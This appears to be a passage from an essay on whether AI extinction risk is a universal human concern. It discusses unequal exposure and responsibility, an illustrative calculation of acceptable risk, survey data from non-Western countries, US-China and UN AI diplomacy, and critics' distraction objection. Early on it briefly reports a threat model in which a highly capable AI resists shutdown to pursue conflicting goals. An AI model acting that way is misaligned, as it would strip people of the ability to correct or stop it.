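- Gain: everyone will benefit if AI goes well.
- Representation: somebody may speak for humanity about AI.

A critic can accept the claim about exposure and reject the other three. The public statements on AI mostly make the claim about exposure, but supporters who say what "humanity" wants or is doing also make claims about representation and responsibility.

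### Exposure and responsibility

Extinction by definition kills everyone, so the claim that everyone is exposed holds in that case. Money and citizenship would protect nobody, and the decolonial objection that "humanity" really means a privileged part of it does not apply. For anything less than extinction, whether the claim holds depends on the kind of catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes the two routes to extinction that researchers discuss most. In one, people use AI to make weapons such as new pathogens. In the other, a system far more capable than people pursues goals that conflict with theirs and resists being shut down because it could not achieve its goals if it were off.

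A system of that kind would have no reason to spare the rich. A pathogen might not kill everyone, and then wealth would matter a great deal. Rich countries bought most of the early Covid-19 vaccines. During Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, false rumours led people to refuse treatment and attack health workers, and AI makes such rumours easier to produce. The Ebola example comes from *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers and practitioners from Africa. Its description of the risks of the most advanced models as "universal (although their distribution and impact will not be equal)" fits every AI catastrophe except extinction.

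Responsibility for the danger is much less widely shared. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable models, and their governments allow it. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) cites an estimate that Africa accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of the world's production of machine-learning and large language models. A student in Lagos who uses a chatbot adds a little to its maker's revenue, but she has no say in what the company builds next. Saying that humanity is racing to build superintelligence therefore conceals who is racing. Malm and Hornborg made the same complaint about attributing the steam engine to "humanity".

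People who did not cause a danger may still have a duty to help prevent it. Iluobe and Selvan argue that African governments should join international work on AI safety now, because rules and infrastructure will be hard to change later. This argument appeals mainly to those governments' own interests, and it does not make them as responsible as the governments that could stop a dangerous project immediately.

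### How much risk the gains are worth

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity, and the promise of benefits for everyone is a common reason for accepting some risk. Many people doubt that everyone will benefit. In a Pew survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). According to a Russian news summary, АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), people in every country were more likely to think that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than that it would narrow it. Pakistan had the largest share of people who expected the gap to narrow, at 24 per cent.

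The gap can widen even if everyone gains, as long as the rich gain more, but some people may lose outright. Segun and colleagues cite a forecast that India and sub-Saharan Africa will supply about two-thirds of the world's new workers in the coming years, and note that entry-level jobs are the most vulnerable to AI.

Unequal gains matter even when everyone faces the same risk of extinction. Suppose survival is worth 100 to each person and extinction nothing. Faster AI development adds a gain *g* if all goes well, but it also brings a probability *p* of extinction that slower development would avoid.

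1. Slower development is worth 100.
2. Faster development is worth (1 − *p*) × (100 + *g*).
3. Faster development is therefore worth the risk only if *p* is below *g* ÷ (100 + *g*).

Now let faster AI add 10 for one group of people and 1 for another.

| | Group that gains 10 | Group that gains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest extinction risk worth accepting | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Value of faster development at a 5% risk | 104.5 | 95.95 |
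| Benefit of cutting the risk from 5% to 4% | 1.10 | 1.01 |

Both groups share a stake in reducing the risk, since a reduction is worth almost the same to each. But at a risk of 5 per cent, the group that gains more would go ahead and the other would refuse. If the groups are equal in size, a planner who averages their gains will accept any risk up to 5.2 per cent, and so would go ahead at 5 per cent even though half the world would do better to wait.

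The disagreement grows when some people can partly escape the catastrophe. If people would lose an amount *L* rather than their lives, the highest risk worth accepting becomes *g* ÷ (*L* + *g*). If the group that gains 10 would lose 20 and the group that gains 1 would lose 60, their limits are 33 per cent and 1.6 per cent. Anyone AI would leave worse off even if all went well, such as a call-centre worker who loses her job and finds no other, has no reason to accept any risk.

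The numbers are illustrative, and the group with more to gain need not be the rich. Someone with an untreated disease may gain more from faster medical research than a healthy engineer in California. In a 2026 survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in ten African and South Asian countries, described by the South African site Stuff, nearly 80 per cent expected AI to improve their education. If they are right, some of them may belong to the group that would accept more risk. The calculation shows only that people can share a danger and still reasonably disagree about how much of it to accept. A company that decides this for everyone imposes its own answer, even if it sincerely wants everyone to survive.

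### Views on AI risk outside the West

African governments talk mostly about what AI can do for development. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, put this priority bluntly when he said, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI." Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also examined the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union, and found that all of these gave development a high priority. They rated the attention to safety as low in six countries' strategies and high only in Morocco's and Nigeria's. When officials discussed safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and lost jobs, and said little about advanced systems escaping human control or a few states and companies gaining too much power.

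Iluobe and Selvan consider this neglect a mistake. The dangers they say governments neglect include dependence on foreign technology, which also worries decolonial writers, and Kenya's strategy lists "data colonialism" among its challenges. This shared worry gives them a reply to a critic who, seeing that they thank people they met at an Effective Altruism conference, suspects them of judging Africa by the concerns of a movement that Gebru and Torres attack.

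Researchers outside the West are often more worried than their governments. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8 per cent of the African states they had data on showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. They want an African AI Safety Institute, tests of AI models in more than 25 African languages and a yearly safety forum at the African Union. In China, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University helped write *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which warned that people could irreversibly lose control of AI systems.

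Public opinion about AI does not divide neatly between the West and everyone else. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) gives 2025 survey results for Generation Z adults in 33 markets. The share who called the dangers of AI "very serious" was 40 per cent in both India and the United States, 39 per cent in Indonesia and South Africa, 34 per cent in Kenya, 33 per cent in Mexico, 23 per cent in Brazil, and 13 per cent in both China and Italy. Young Kenyans were about twice as likely to give this answer as young people in Sweden or the Netherlands, but GlobeScan did the survey online, so it probably missed many poor and rural Kenyans.

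In 2024, The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, commissioned a poll of 10,659 people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the United States. According to the group's *Existential threats*, 60 per cent saw AI as a significant threat, compared with 76 per cent for climate change. The AI figure combines all five countries, but only about a fifth of respondents were American.

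Other surveys found more optimism outside the West. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm. Loss of human control over AI was among the most common fears, yet people in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most hopeful about AI's effect on society, and people in the United States and Canada were the least hopeful. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies trust AI more and are more likely to think its benefits outweigh its risks, after allowing for age and education.

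Surveys by Gallup and Pew from September 2026 seem to conflict. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries. In 34 of them, more adults felt positive than negative about AI, as Chalfant (2026) notes in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. In most of Pew's 37 countries, more people were concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In both Brazil and the United States, 52 per cent were mainly concerned. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference, since someone can feel positive about a technology and still worry about its spread. Both organisations found high levels of worry in richer or Western countries.

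None of these results measures fear of extinction outside the West. GlobeScan asked about "the dangers of artificial intelligence", which may have made people think of fraud or unemployment. In Latin America, *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) uses answers from more than 48,000 people in 16 countries, but it is about the fear of losing jobs. Even in the West, the answer depends heavily on the question. In a Politico poll in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, between 55 and 65 per cent of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*. But YouGov's *English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* reports that only 9 to 16 per cent of people in Western countries included AI when asked to pick the three most likely causes of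 human extinction from a list.

Calling concern about AI Western therefore ignores the many people elsewhere who share it. A critic who assumes that African safety researchers have merely absorbed other people's fears also denies their capacity to choose ideas for themselves, which Táíwò defends. But the surveys don't show that people outside the West rank extinction first among AI's dangers, and many of their governments clearly do not, so advocates are wrong to claim that the whole world shares the priorities of the Center for AI Safety.

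### Who speaks for humanity in AI diplomacy

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in a developing country. Britain had called the first a "safety" summit, but India's government chose "impact" and organised its summit around people, planet and progress, which suited the priorities that Iluobe and Selvan found in Africa. A host's choice of theme is weak evidence of what its citizens think, however, since young Indians were as likely as young Americans to call AI's dangers very serious.

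The United Nations has a stronger claim to represent the world than any summit host. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. Most of the peoples who had no seat when the UN adopted the Universal Declaration now have one. But the panel can only assess evidence, the dialogue cannot bind anyone, and neither may deal with military uses of AI. Technical work on safety happens mostly outside the UN, and Iluobe and Selvan note that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

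The United States and China, the governments with the most power over advanced AI, have meanwhile been talking to each other. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from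 the talks included this agreement.

The American and Chinese governments rule about a fifth of the world's people, and nobody else authorised them to negotiate. They don't necessarily claim to act for anyone else. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes four American senators who warned of catastrophic effects from AI and described these as risks to "the American public". People in other countries may not want the two governments to represent them either. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that people in 25 countries were more likely to trust their own country or the European Union to regulate AI than the United States or China, although several of those countries belong to the EU.

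An agreement can still protect people who had no part in it. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which reduced radioactive fallout for everyone. If Washington and Beijing prevented an AI catastrophe, a farmer in Malawi would benefit in the same way. But she would have reason to object if they also decided how much risk was acceptable. Both countries expect large gains from AI, so they might accept a 9 per cent risk of catastrophe where she would accept only 1 per cent.

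"Human control" also does not specify which humans are in control. An officer who approves an air strike keeps the weapon under human control, regardless of what it does to the people below. Segun and colleagues worry about Ugandan police using facial recognition against the government's opponents, and that system would endanger those opponents even if it always obeyed the police. Keeping AI under human control may be necessary to prevent extinction, but it does not protect people from those who control it.

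### Where the comparison with climate change fails

Human extinction caused by AI fits Chakrabarty's idea of a universal based on shared catastrophe better than climate change does, since even the rich would not survive it. But it is still a forecast, whereas scientists have already measured global warming and people are already dying from it.

The chapter *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* explains why AI is harder to predict than climate change. Scientists agree that the climate is changing, though they still argue about how fast and how far. Nobody can predict future inventions in the same way, because anyone who knew in detail how a future technology worked could probably build it now. This is a good reason to distrust precise dates and probabilities for an AI catastrophe, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger, since a city can prepare for an epidemic without knowing which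 disease will cause it.

Critics of species thinking could show that climate damage fell hardest on the poor because the damage had already happened. Researchers can also show who is harmed most by the ordinary failures of AI. Segun and colleagues cite a 2018 test of facial analysis software by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that the software made errors on 0.8 per cent of light-skinned men and 34.7 per cent of dark-skinned women. Arguments from climate justice therefore apply well to the harm AI does now. They have little bearing on extinction, because there is no past damage to study and everyone would suffer.

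Responsibility for AI risk also differs from responsibility for climate change. Rich countries owe something for the damage their past emissions have done. Nobody owes compensation for an AI catastrophe that has not occurred, so the special duties of AI companies and their governments have to rest on their present power. Poor countries can also ask for a fair share of the emissions that remain before the world passes a temperature limit, but a fair share of extinction risk would help nobody, because a disaster in one laboratory could kill everyone. However, stopping the most dangerous AI projects would require far fewer people to change what they do than ending the use of coal and oil would.

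### The distraction objection

Many critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues set out a common version of this argument:

1. Talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy and turns companies and politicians towards the future.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI already does.
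3. It therefore distracts from that harm.

They reply that nobody has shown that talk of extinction caused the investment boom. The success of ChatGPT explains the boom more simply, and may also explain the increase in fear. Extra money and attention could help with both present and future dangers. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the objection about missing evidence is sound regardless of his affiliation.

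Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make a better case for the critics. They work for AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin and Zurich, and they accept that long-term risks deserve attention. Their main complaint is about an "illusion of neutrality". Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a policy to prevent it can look politically neutral. But that agreement does not settle how much to spend on prevention, what to postpone or whose rights to limit. If campaigners treat it as settling these questions, those who define the danger also decide what everyone else must give up. Silva and Oduro's finding that safety papers rarely mention race gives this complaint some support.

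Loi and colleagues also object to false precision. A casino can work out the odds of roulette from many spins, but a probability of extinction by AI is somebody's personal judgement. Anyone who multiplies it by trillions of future lives can make every present injustice look trivial. The calculation of acceptable risk above avoids this multiplication because it counts only what living people stand to gain and lose. It still faces their objection that some wrongs cannot be offset by any benefit. On a view based on rights, a group that gains 10 may not impose even a small risk of death on others without their consent, even if the average outcome is very favourable.

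Loi and colleagues also argue that human rights violations can weaken democracy, and that weak democracies may be unable to cooperate against a threat to everyone. If so, neglecting present abuses to prevent extinction could make extinction more likely, so advocates of AI safety should take the argument seriously. Loi and colleagues admit that they would need empirical research to show how much this matters.

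Their case is weaker when they say that concern about long-term risks conveniently doesn't threaten AI companies' business models. That may be true of research grants, but a ban on superintelligence would cost the leading companies a great deal. AI has also become much more capable since they wrote in September 2025, which makes it harder to dismiss very powerful systems as speculation. They do not show that the risk of extinction is small.

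The two sides often need the same work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that many dealt with faults in existing systems, such as poor monitoring and weakness against deliberate attacks. It warns that if people come to see AI safety as a campaign against extinction, those who doubt that danger may resist useful safety measures. The African institute that Segun and colleagues propose could test the same model for election disinformation and for help with making pathogens, which would give Africans some say in which to deal with first.
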